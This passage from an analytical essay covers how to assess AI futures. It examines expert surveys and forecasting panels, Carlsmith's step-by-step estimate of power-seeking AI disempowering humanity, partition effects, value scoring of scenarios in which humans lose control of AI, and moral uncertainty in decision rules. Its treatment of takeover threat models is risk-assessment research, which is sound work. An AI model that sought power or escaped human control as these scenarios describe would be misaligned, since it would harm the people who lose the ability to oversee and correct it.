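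The survey's questions about timing are more useful for the first scenario, in which AI has not matched skilled humans by then, but the answers conflict. The researchers gave an even chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, compared with 2047 in the previous edition. They gave an even chance that by 2098 all occupations could be automated. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet the two dates are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts says it is unclear why. An assessor who used only the question about tasks would give the first scenario less than half the weight, while one who used only the question about occupations would give it far more.

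Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. People also commonly suspect that worried researchers are more likely to respond. AI Impacts answers that its invitations do not mention risk and that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. It adds that the median estimate was 5% both for people who had given the subject little or no thought and for everyone else.

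This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the result. But it means that people who could hardly remember considering the question gave the same figure as the whole group. For many of them, 5% may have meant "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". AI Impacts itself describes its results as rough estimates that should prompt closer analysis rather than action on the exact numbers.

The choice of respondents can affect the results far more than the wording of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a similar question of people attending an event at Harvard about this risk, and their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. AI Impacts' sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The probability people give to disaster also doesn't determine what they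 think should be done about it. In AI Impacts' survey, 34% of researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI progressed faster over the next five years, 34% if it progressed more slowly, and 29% if it continued at its current speed.

### Forecasting panels

Publishing research on AI and predicting its future are different skills, so the Forecasting Research Institute compares experts with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the institute's 2022 tournament, in which participants estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters.

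The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. According to its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The estimates differed by a factor of more than 160, even though the groups had discussed each other's arguments.

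Since 2025, the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. In the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters were fairly close on many questions, as the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) show:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
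| **AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050** | 62% | 70% |
| **AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time** | 2030 | 2028 |
| **Most panel members agree that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100** | 2050 | 2047 |
| **Share who expect AI to be good for the United States over 20 years** | 57.5% | 69.8% |

The superforecasters expect slightly faster progress and are more likely to expect a serious accident or attack, but more of them think AI will be good for the country overall. The probability given to "AI causes a disaster" is therefore a poor guide to the probability of a bad future.

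The panel's timing forecasts also help estimate the probability of the first scenario. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, there is a 25% chance that they agree by 2039 and a 50% chance that they agree by 2050. Multiplying gives roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so AGI would probably not exist by 2045. The six scenarios use a lower level of AI, which should be reached sooner.

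The panel's record so far suggests moving the dates earlier still. In April and May 2026, the institute asked how long a software task the best AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, which measures this, reported that one system had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The institute had already suggested, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

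Superforecasters predicted AI progress less accurately than experts in the 2022 tournament. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a reference page with a machine-written summary, reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that later occurred, while experts gave 24.6%. For example, superforecasters expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025.

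These errors are a reason to give less weight to the first scenario. They are weaker evidence about whether humans will keep control, because someone can be wrong about the speed of progress and right about its consequences. Nobody has a track record of predicting catastrophes in 2100, because those forecasts can't be checked yet.

Assessors also have to check what a published figure measures. The panel's first report gave 23% for a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. The institute had asked what share of panel members would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest to reality. It corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. An expected share of votes is not a probability. If everyone were certain that reality would fall between two scenarios and that opinion would split evenly, each scenario would get 50% of the votes, although neither would come true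 as described.

### Multiplying conditional steps

Instead of asking for the probability of an outcome directly, an assessor can break it into steps and estimate how likely each one is if all the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole chain. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), for a catastrophe by 2070:

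| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| **People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform humans at important tasks** | 65% | 65% |
| **There are strong incentives to build and use them** | 80% | 52% |
| **Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use** | 40% | 20.8% |
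| **Some systems in use seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage** | 65% | 13.5% |
| **This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power** | 40% | 5.4% |
| **That loss is an existential catastrophe** | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

The last step, unlike the others, is partly a moral judgement. Whether a future without human power destroys what is valuable depends on how people live in it and on whether the AI systems' own lives have value. An assessor using the six scenarios can stop before this step, at 5.4%, divide that probability between the fourth and fifth scenarios according to how people would fare, and leave the moral judgement until later.

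Critics disagree about whether the method makes the answer too low or too high. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people who list many steps tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so the product shrinks with every step they add. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and ten give 11%, even if the additional steps only describe the same events in more detail. People also find it hard to imagine that all the earlier steps have happened. If AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, the world would be much more dangerous than most people expect today, and the next step might be more than 40% likely.

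Nate Soares made this objection in a review of Carlsmith's report and arrived at a probability of more than 75%. The reply is that the objection is a reason to estimate each step more carefully, and that an unstructured guess has biases too. A simple check is to merge two steps and estimate them again. If someone's estimates for the separate steps multiply to 26%, but they give the merged step 50%, they have to work out which answer they believe. It also helps to write out the steps to a good outcome, which may need just as many. Licensing, for instance, works only if a government passes the law, inspectors can detect dangerous systems, companies obey, and other countries do the same.

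A single chain of premises also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. People might lose power gradually, without any AI system seeking it, or a small group might use obedient systems to seize it. Carlsmith acknowledged that power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all his premises would raise the total. His product is therefore the probability of one route, and an assessor has to add the probabilities of the others without counting any future twice.

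Sceptics such as David Thorstad, whose own estimate was far below 1%, find several of the steps poorly supported. Multiplying the probabilities magnifies these disagreements. Giving all six steps 90% produces a total of 53%, while giving them all 50% produces 1.6%. Separating the steps does at least let people see where they disagree. Two people who differ only on the third step can look for evidence about how hard it is to make AI systems safe, which is more productive than comparing final estimates.

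### How the list of scenarios changes the weights

Someone with no idea how likely the scenarios are may give them all the same weight. If there are four scenarios and one is bad, the bad one gets 25%. If a colleague then splits it into extinction, dictatorship and slow decline, three of the six scenarios are bad and together they get 50%, although nobody has learned anything about the world. This is called partition dependence.

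People who do not deliberately give equal weights make a milder version of the same mistake. In a 1978 experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people how often various causes keep a car from starting. People given a full list of causes attributed about 8% of cases to "all other problems". A second group got a list with several of those causes removed. To be consistent with the first group, they should have attributed about 47% of cases to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%, and even car mechanics made this error.

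Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked the same question about the weather in two ways. One group estimated the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week, and the other estimated the chance that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The median answer was about 30% in the first group and 15% in the second. The first wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest day or that it won't, while the second suggests seven, one for each day.

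Fox and Clemen (2005) found the same pattern in five studies. They think people start by dividing probability equally among the listed possibilities and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

Almost everyone knows little about the long-run effects of superintelligence, so the bias could be strong there. Two of the five classes in the expert surveys are bad, and equal weights would give them 40% together. The older survey's figure of about one in three is not far below that, and nobody can tell how much of it reflects the researchers' beliefs and how much reflects the number of classes they were offered. AI Impacts' 2023 results are more reassuring, because the median was 5% both for the "extremely bad" class and for most versions of the direct question about extinction.

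The experiment with the car also suggests that people will give "none of these" too little weight, because they find it hard to imagine what they have left out. The set of six is also only one way of dividing the future. Giving its first five scenarios equal weight puts 40% on loss of control. Going through the tree's questions in order and giving each answer 50% puts only 25% on it, because half of the probability stays with the scenario in which AI never reaches that level.

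Any list of scenarios influences the probabilities people give, but assessors can roughly estimate this effect by asking different groups in different formats. One group might receive the six scenarios, another the tree, and a third a list that splits the good futures more finely than the bad ones. If the probability of "most people are dead or far worse off" changes from 5% to 15% between groups, assessors should report both figures.

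### Ranges in place of single values

A range such as "between 1% and 20%" shows how uncertain an estimate is, which a single figure would hide. The IPCC expresses ranges in words, using "likely", for example, to mean a probability of at least 66%. Across a set of scenarios, the lowest values must add up to no more than 100% and the highest to at least 100%. Otherwise, no choice of one probability from each range could total 100%.

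Ranges widen quickly when multiplied. Suppose an assessor gives Carlsmith's six steps low values of 50%, 70%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 90%, and high values of 80%, 90%, 60%, 80%, 60% and 100%. None of these ranges looks especially wide, but the product is 0.6% at the low end and 21% at the high end. With AI, the estimates may all be wrong in the same direction, which makes both ends more plausible than they would be if the errors were independent. For example, someone who underestimates how hard AI systems are to control will probably give the third, fourth and fifth steps probabilities that are too low.

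A range can also represent disagreement between people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between them, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Averaging the forecasts hides the disagreement. The arithmetic mean of the 20% and 0.12% from the institute's two groups is about 10%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. Multiplying the two groups' odds (1 to 4 and about 1 to 832) and taking the square root gives a probability of about 1.7%. The two methods' results differ by a factor of about six, and neither group believes either figure.

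The arithmetic mean makes sense if the assessor thinks one of the groups is right but cannot tell which. If the risk is equally likely to be 20% or almost zero, the overall risk is about 10%. If both groups are partly right, a figure between theirs on a logarithmic scale may be better. An assessor who cannot decide should use the whole range and check whether the verdict changes within it.

A range from 0% to 100% would always include the true probability, but it would be useless because it rules nothing out. A useful range must be narrower, so the person setting it should be able to explain why the true value is unlikely to lie outside it, just as they would have to defend a single number.

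### Separate probabilities for each option

A state of the world has the same probability whichever policy a government chooses, but the six scenarios are outcomes, so each option needs its own set of weights. Imagining 100 possible futures under each option makes this easier. The following numbers are invented:

| Scenario in 2045 | Fast development | Slow development under licence |
|---|---|---|
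| **1. AI has not reached that level** | 35 | 55 |
| **2. Humans control it, most people share in the gains** | 30 | 24 |
| **3. Humans control it, a small group keeps most of the power and wealth** | 18 | 12 |
| **4. Humans have lost control, most people live well** | 3 | 1 |
| **5. Humans have lost control, most people are dead or far worse off** | 9 | 3 |
| **6. None of these** | 5 | 5 |

In this example, AI reaches the level of skilled humans in 60 futures under fast development, and humans lose control in 12 of those (20%). Under slow development, AI reaches that level in 40 futures, and humans lose control in 4 of those (10%). Slow development therefore makes advanced AI both less likely before 2045 and safer if it arrives. Making it less likely before 2045 may only postpone the danger, so an assessor who cares about later generations should not count that as a full success.

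If an assessor gives the scenarios the same probabilities under both options, the options will come out equally good, whatever value scores the scenarios receive. This would happen if the assessor used an expert survey's figure for both. When researchers put extinction or disempowerment at 10%, they are averaging over everything they think governments and companies might do. Someone may give a low figure because they expect strict regulation, so it would be a mistake to use that figure to argue that regulation is unnecessary.

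Some recent estimates do come with conditions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts on AI risks, only nine of whom reported working for a leading AI company. Apparently referring to this study, NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody introduces more safeguards. It defines such harm as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. That is close to a probability for the option of doing nothing more, but comparing the options would also require the probability with more safeguards.

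The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median expert put the chance at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A policy of slowing AI down might reduce the risk by less than these eight percentage points. Progress might be slow because advanced AI turns out to be very hard to build, and then the danger would be low for a reason that no law could create. If a licensing law were the only cause of the delay, companies might build the same systems ten years later. To estimate the law's effect, an assessor has to compare the probability of a catastrophe if the government passed it with the probability if it did not, leaving everything else about the world as uncertain as it is today.

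## Judging how good or bad each scenario is

In the invented example, slow development under licence made it less likely that humans lose control of AI, but also less likely that most people share in large gains from it. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how much better some futures are than others, so an assessor needs a value score for each scenario as well as a probability.

### Ranks, gambles and scores

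The simplest method is to rank the scenarios. Most people would put the second scenario (humans control AI, most people share in the gains) first and the fifth (humans have lost control, most people are dead or far worse off) last, and disagree about the order of the others. But a ranking doesn't show how much better one scenario is than another, so it can't be combined with probabilities. Two people may both prefer the second scenario to the first (AI has not matched skilled humans) but disagree about whether the improvement is worth a 1% risk of the fifth.

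Gambles can measure how much better one scenario is than another. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, gives extinction a score of 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach a score of 1. Another future scores 0.5 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction.

Häggström cites a similar answer from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction someone would accept for the sake of continued AI development, and puts his own at 2%. If success would bring a future worth 100, then going without advanced AI is worth about 98 to him. But Aaronson assumes that humanity would face other serious dangers without AI, so 98 is his score for a risky future. Someone who gave the same answer but expected a safe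 future without AI would have different values.

The scale also has to extend below zero, because some people would prefer extinction to a future full of suffering. A harder problem is that the gambles work only if people can compare any two futures. Tasioulas (2022) doubts that they can in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*. He argues that teaching may suit someone better than surgery without any one profession being the best for them. Similarly, an assessor may compare a future with longer lives to one with more self-government and think that neither is better, but that they aren't exactly equal either. The assessor should then give each future a range of scores and check whether the verdict changes within those ranges.

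### Swing weights

Few people can score a whole future at once, so decision analysts usually score it on several criteria, such as health and freedom. They then weight each score and add up the results, but the weights are easy to get wrong.

Suppose people live to 84 on average under a dictatorship in future A, and to 82 in a democracy in future B. An assessor compares the two futures on health and politics, giving the better one 100 and the worse one 0 on each criterion. The assessor considers health more important and gives it 70% of the weight. Future A then scores 70 and future B scores 30, so two extra years of life outweigh democracy.

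Now the assessor adds future C, a dictatorship after a catastrophe, in which people live to 40. Because 40 is now the lowest life expectancy, B's health score rises from 0 to 95, and its total to 97. A stays at 70, so B now ranks above A even though neither future has changed. The weights were meaningless because "health matters more than democracy" doesn't specify how much health or how much democracy.

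Swing weights correct this. The assessor imagines a future with the worst level on every criterion and chooses the criterion they would most want to move to its best level. That swing gets 100 points, and they rate the others against it. With only A and B, the swing from dictatorship to democracy might get 100 points and the swing from 82 to 84 years 20, so B wins by 80. With C added, the health swing runs from 40 to 84 years. This is 22 times as long, so it gets 440 points on the same scale if every year is worth the same. A now has 440 points and B has 420 + 100 = 520, so B still wins by 80.

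Adding up points assumes that enough of one good can always make up for a lack of another. Moorhouse and MacAskill multiply instead. They compare a good future to a good life. Someone with friends, money and interesting work may still be far from the best life if they are in constant pain. If a future scores 90% on four criteria and 10% on the fifth, the average is 74%, but the product is less than 7%. Multiplying also has faults. Adding any criterion that scores below 100% lowers the result, and a single zero makes the whole result zero. An assessor should multiply only where one good is worth little without the other.

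### People alive now and people who may never exist

In Häggström's example of a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, moving from a person-affecting to an impersonal view multiplied the expected toll by 1.25 million, from 8,000 deaths to 10 billion. The choice between these views is therefore likely to affect the scoring more than any other choice.

Supporters of the person-affecting view argue that death takes something from a person, while never being conceived deprives nobody. The view's main difficulty is that AI policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century, fast and slow development would probably have led to almost entirely different people. On a strict person-affecting view, these people's lives do not count, even if one option makes them miserable. Some philosophers respond by counting the misery of possible people but not their happiness, though they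 then have to explain why that doesn't make it wrong to have children.

The impersonal view avoids this problem, but its supporters disagree about how to combine the number of lives with their quality. Suppose one future has 10 billion people with a welfare of 80 each, and another has 100 billion with a welfare of 10 each. On the total view, which adds up all welfare, the larger population is better, with 1,000 billion against 800 billion. On a critical-level view, only the part of each person's welfare above some threshold adds value. With a threshold of 5, the smaller population is better, with 750 billion against 500 billion.

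Very large populations also make scenarios harder to judge. Bostrom's highest estimates include people in other galaxies and minds running on computers. Under some of these estimates, even a risk of 10^-30 means trillions of expected deaths, and Häggström thinks crossing a street has a greater chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe. He sees much to recommend in longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, but does not base his own argument on it.

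### AI systems that might have interests

If AI systems can suffer or flourish, they may affect the score more than humans do. Suppose the second scenario contains 10 billion people and a trillion AI systems, and the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that these systems have interests. The expected number of AI systems with interests is then 50 billion, five times the number of people. If their lives are bad, the scenario that looked best could be one of the worst. The calculation also depends on what counts as one AI system, and nobody has settled whether that is a model, a running copy or a single conversation.

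Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the risks of giving digital beings too few rights or too many. If people own digital beings as they own software today, those beings may live far worse lives than they could have, and on some views owning them is wrong even if the beings enjoy their work. If digital beings get full voting rights and multiply quickly, they will soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster on the view that human values are especially important.

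The moral status of AI also affects the fourth scenario, in which humans have lost control but most people live well. Someone who counts only humans will probably score it below the second, while someone who counts all beings equally may score it higher if the AI systems flourish. In a discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill's announcement of a series of essays, readers quote an exchange about a similar case. The economist Tyler Cowen doubted that any utilitarian would side with aliens who could be happier on Earth than humans are, and the philosopher Peter Singer replied that he would.

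An assessor can't settle whether AI systems count morally, but can score each scenario twice, once counting them and once not. Averaging the two scores would hide how much they differ.

### Distribution, autonomy and participation

Average welfare does not show how welfare is distributed. In one future, everyone has a welfare of 60. In another, half the people have 95 and half have 30, which gives a higher average of 62.5. Many people would still prefer the first. An assessor can represent this preference by counting each person's first 50 points twice. The equal future then averages 110 and the unequal one 102.5. The threshold of 50 and the double weight are moral judgements, which the assessor should state.

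Tasioulas argues that ethics must consider more than welfare. He objects to the idea, which he finds common among AI scientists, that ethics means satisfying as many preferences as possible, because people's preferences may be racist, misinformed or adapted to oppression. He also thinks that a good life consists of taking part in worthwhile activities, so a government could not give people good lives by putting a happiness drug in the water supply.

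If AI did most office work, Tasioulas thinks a basic income would hardly be enough unless art, friendship, play or religion could replace the fulfilment people find in their jobs. He thinks democracy may lead to better decisions, but he also values it because taking part affirms that citizens are free and equal. A future governed by a wise AI system would lack that affirmation even if every decision were correct. An assessor who has already counted the happiness people get from self-government should add only the value of this affirmation, to avoid counting the same good twice.

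The following scores are invented. In each column, the worst scenario gets 0 and the best gets 100.

| Scenario in 2045 | Welfare of people alive now | Welfare of everyone, including future people | Welfare, freedom and participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. AI has not reached that level** | 40 | 75 | 70 |
| **2. Humans control it, most people share in the gains** | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **3. Humans control it, a small group keeps most of the power and wealth** | 60 | 40 | 20 |
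| **4. Humans have lost control, most people live well** | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| **5. Humans have lost control, most people are dead or far worse off** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **6. None of these** | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first scenario scores only 40 in the first column because many people now alive would die before AI could help cure them. It scores 75 in the second column because later generations could still get the benefits. The third scenario scores lower in the second column than in the first because a small group might keep its power for centuries.

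### Survival and flourishing

Much writing about the long-term future concentrates on preventing extinction. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that the differences between futures in which humanity survives may matter more. He multiplies two quantities. "Surviving" is the probability that humanity avoids extinction and other catastrophes that would leave the future almost worthless. "Flourishing" is how good the future will be if it does, as a percentage of the best feasible future. His illustrative figures, which are close to his own views, are 80% and 10%:

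| | Surviving | Flourishing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Now** | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| **Nobody has to fear a catastrophe** | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| **Every surviving future is the best feasible one** | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Removing all risk of catastrophe gains 2 percentage points, while raising flourishing from 10% to 100% gains 72, which is 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

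The argument depends on the 10% figure. If surviving futures were 90% as good as possible, eliminating catastrophe would gain 18 points and perfecting the future only 8. In general, flourishing has more room for improvement than survival whenever its percentage is lower.

Moorhouse and MacAskill defend a low figure by describing a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live freely, without war or environmental destruction. They argue that this utopia could still lose most of its possible value, for example by mistreating digital beings or staying small. If value is proportional to the resources put to good use, an ideal civilisation filling our whole galaxy would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible.

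But by Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition, a future scores 10% only if it is no better than a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Few people would give up the common-sense utopia for that gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious, and that views on which value is proportional to resources can seem fanatical. They reply that most views that cap value also make a near-best future hard to reach, but someone could just as reasonably conclude that those views are wrong.

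MacAskill considers tractability the strongest objection. A company can do safety research on its own, but rules on the rights of AI systems or the ownership of space would need agreement between many countries. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) makes a related criticism of one of his earlier books, that he has no theory of entrenched moral disagreement or of the political backlash his project might provoke. One reader who responded to his announcement thought humanity's survival was much less certain than he assumed. Another pointed out that survival could be bad if it led to vast numbers of suffering animals or digital minds. A third found it hard to think of measures that reliably promote flourishing, while preventing extinction often seemed one of the most reliable things to do.

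The level of flourishing and the risk of catastrophe may also be linked. In a supplement to the essay collection *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Phil Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. Flourishing is 19% and the risk of catastrophe 2% in the well-run world, compared with 1% and 38% in the badly run one. Expected flourishing across the two is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world, so expected flourishing falls to 1.9% and preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what it seemed. One reader suggested that higher risk might instead go with more flourishing, because competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous but has also driven much of human progress.

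*Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), gives an example in which eliminating extinction risk does more harm than good. A world government would reduce the risk from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. The expected value would be 99% of its potential without the world government and 95% with it. A reader objected that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would struggle to agree on which values to promote. That is a good reason to expect more from treaties against catastrophe, but it does not make the third scenario any better. An assessor should compare the second and third scenarios as carefully as survival and extinction.

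### When moral theories disagree

The three columns of scores lead to different rankings, and few people are certain which column is right. One response, called maximising expected choiceworthiness, treats this like any other uncertainty. The assessor gives each moral theory a probability of being correct, multiplies its scores by that probability, and adds the results for each scenario. Suppose the first column has a 60% chance of being right and the second 40%. The first scenario then gets 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 75 = 54, and the third gets 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52.

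The scores are hard to combine because the theories have no common unit. Doubling every score in the first column doesn't change that theory's judgments, because the order and the relative gaps stay the same. But the combined scores become 78 for the first scenario and 88 for the third, which reverses the result.

Counting in lives instead of points doesn't help, because a view that someone considers almost certainly false can still account for almost the entire total. With Häggström's figures, someone who gives the impersonal view a 1% chance of being right gets 100 million expected deaths from that view and about 8,000 from the other.

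The invented table avoids this by stretching each theory's scores to run from 0 to 100. That gives a theory on which little is at stake as much influence as one on which a great deal is at stake. It also makes the result depend on which scenarios are included, as with the weights for health and democracy. Another method gives each theory's scores the same variance, but there is no agreement on which method is right.

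A moral parliament, which Bostrom developed with the philosopher Toby Ord, replaces the sum with a negotiation. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and they bargain over what to do. Under simple majority voting, a theory with 60% of the delegates would always win, so Bostrom suggests that the delegates negotiate as if a proposal's chance of passing equalled its share of the votes. The larger group then has a reason to compromise. For example, delegates who care about people now alive might accept strict controls on the most powerful systems in exchange for faster development of medical AI. The method does not need a common unit, but the negotiation is imaginary, so the assessor has to guess what each side would give up.

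The simplest way to handle disagreement between moral theories is to report each theory's result separately. If every theory favours the same option, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice, and if they conflict, readers can at least see which moral question they have to answer. It is best to add a combined score only after the separate results, with the probabilities and scaling method stated beside it. Theories about rights may not fit into any of these scores, because they can forbid an action whatever its outcome.

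### A test case with eleven theories

In *MTEST11*, a technical report from Kent State University, Khan and Prithula (2026) try to compare theories on one scale. They examine 14 propositions about AI policy from the standpoint of 11 theories, including utilitarianism, virtue ethics and environmental ethics. They rate each theory's support for each proposition at one of seven levels, from "direct support" to "directly against", and suggest coding these from +3 to −3.

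The first step is to look for a direct match between the proposition and the theory's values. If there is none, the next step is to look for consequences that would match, and then for conditions under which the proposition would have them. If several answers are equally close, the method uses the one that fits the proposition's tone. This rule favours whoever wrote the proposition. For example, one proposition would give governments a "kill switch" for every AI system and includes the claim that the switch can protect citizens' rights. All eleven theories support it to some degree, although a dictator could use the same switch to silence critics.

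The report promises a method for combining the theories but gives no formula or weights. This matters because adding up the codes can give conflicting totals. For the proposition that the AI industry should regulate itself, the total is +1 in the summary table but −4 in the detailed explanations. Duty-based ethics is coded as conditionally supporting the proposition in the summary but conditionally opposing it in the explanations.

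Even with consistent tables, the total would be hard to interpret. Khan and Prithula note that Rawlsian justice and social contract theory both emphasise fairness, so giving them equal weight would count much of that concern twice. The codes also measure how directly a theory supports something, not how much is at stake. Labelling AI-generated content gets +3 under utilitarianism, which is the maximum, so preventing human extinction could score no higher. One of the propositions, that regulation will stifle innovation, is a prediction, so it can't be morally right or wrong.

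The written explanations are more useful than the codes. For instance, utilitarian support for self-regulation depends on whether it prevents harm better than outside enforcement would. An assessor can check this in each scenario, and may find that it does when three cautious companies lead the field but not in a race.

### Today's standards or those of the inhabitants

If moral views change along with technology, a future may look bad to people today and good to the people living in it. In one version of the office scenario, people stop tying respect to employment, and Tomas is content to coach football and care for his grandfather. He has lost something important by today's standards but not by his own.

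The best argument for judging a scenario by its inhabitants' standards is that past standards were often wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the rise of agriculture have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and that often even the victims did not recognise these as wrong. If people in 1700 had scored our world, they would have marked it down for some of its best features. Today's standards probably contain similar mistakes. The inhabitants would also know what their lives are like, which an assessor can only infer from the scenario's description.

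The counterargument is that people can learn to be satisfied with very little. Tasioulas notes that preferences can adapt to oppression, and Moorhouse and MacAskill add that future people might engineer themselves or their children to be content with mediocre lives. If the inhabitants' approval were enough to make a scenario good, a dictator could raise the third scenario's score through propaganda. We would also be judging each option by standards it had produced, so we would have no common measure for comparing fast and slow development.

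Neither standard is safe on its own. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn against both preserving early 21st-century values forever and letting values drift until they are worthless. MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a society that can find its way to a very good future because many moral views flourish, many options remain open, and people make major decisions thoughtfully. An assessor who follows him would score a future partly by how well its society can correct its mistakes. But valuing that ability is also a present-day value, and someone who believes they already know the right way to live may not share it.

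Assessors can score each scenario by both standards and, where the results differ, ask how people came to hold the new standards. The approval of people like Tomas deserves considerable weight if they changed their minds after years of open argument and could still find paid work, but very little if the companies that replaced them also ran the AI assistants that persuaded them not to mind.

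## Comparing the options across the scenarios

With a probability and a value score for each scenario, an assessor can rank the options. To do so they need a decision rule. The most common one picks the option with the highest expected value: multiply each scenario's score by its probability under that option, then add up the results. The invented probabilities and scores for the six scenarios give these totals:

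| Scores based on | Fast development | Slow development under licence |
|---|---|---|
| **Welfare of people alive now** | 59.7 | 56.5 |
| **Welfare of everyone, including future people** | 67.5 | 73.1 |
| **Welfare, freedom and participation** | 61.4 | 67.7 |

Every row uses the same probabilities, so two people could agree about what AI will do and still choose different options because one of them counts only people now alive. On that view, the scenario in which AI has not matched skilled humans by 2045 scores only 40, and slow development makes that scenario more likely.

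Calculating expected value requires probabilities, but advanced AI involves deep uncertainty, meaning that informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, on how the relevant part of the world works, or on how to value the outcomes. Decision rules that do not use probabilities compare the options within each state of the world, so they do not work well with the six scenarios, which are outcomes rather than states of the world. For example, fast and slow development can both end with most people dead or far worse off, so a rule based only on the worst scenario would rank them equally.

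### One table and three sets of weights

The next table, also invented, uses states of the world instead. A score of 0 stands for a catastrophe.

| | Safe AI is easy, institutions are sound | Safe AI is easy, but power concentrates | Safe AI is hard, but delay helps | Safe AI is hard, and delay does not help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast development** | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| **Slow development under licence** | 80 | 55 | 60 | 0 |
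| **Moratorium** | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Slow development loses 20 points in the first state because the benefits arrive later. It gains 15 in the second because licensing gives governments some time to limit the power of the leading companies. The extra years let researchers solve the safety problem in the third state but not in the fourth. The moratorium scores 35 in every state because nobody builds advanced AI, so it makes no difference how hard safety would have been.

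Suppose an assessor gives the four states probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected value of slow development is 0.4 × 80 + 0.3 × 55 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 60.5, the highest of the three. An optimist and a pessimist who accept every score in the table reach different verdicts:

| Probabilities of the four states | Fast | Slow | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Middle view: 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1** | 52 | **60.5** | 35 |
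| **Optimist: 0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05** | **78** | 70 | 35 |
| **Pessimist: 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7** | 14 | 19.5 | **35** |

Expected value has the advantage of using everything the assessor believes about likelihoods and stakes. Decision theorists have also proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if they were maximising the expected value of some set of scores. The proofs do not depend on repetition, although people sometimes object that averages make sense only for repeated bets and that humanity will develop advanced AI only once. Scores derived from choices between gambles also already reflect how much risk someone is willing to take.

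The objection from deep uncertainty is harder to answer. All three assessors get totals that look equally precise, and readers can't tell from the arithmetic whose probabilities to trust. Under the rule, a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss can also outweigh everything else, and people are worst at estimating tiny probabilities.

### The best worst case

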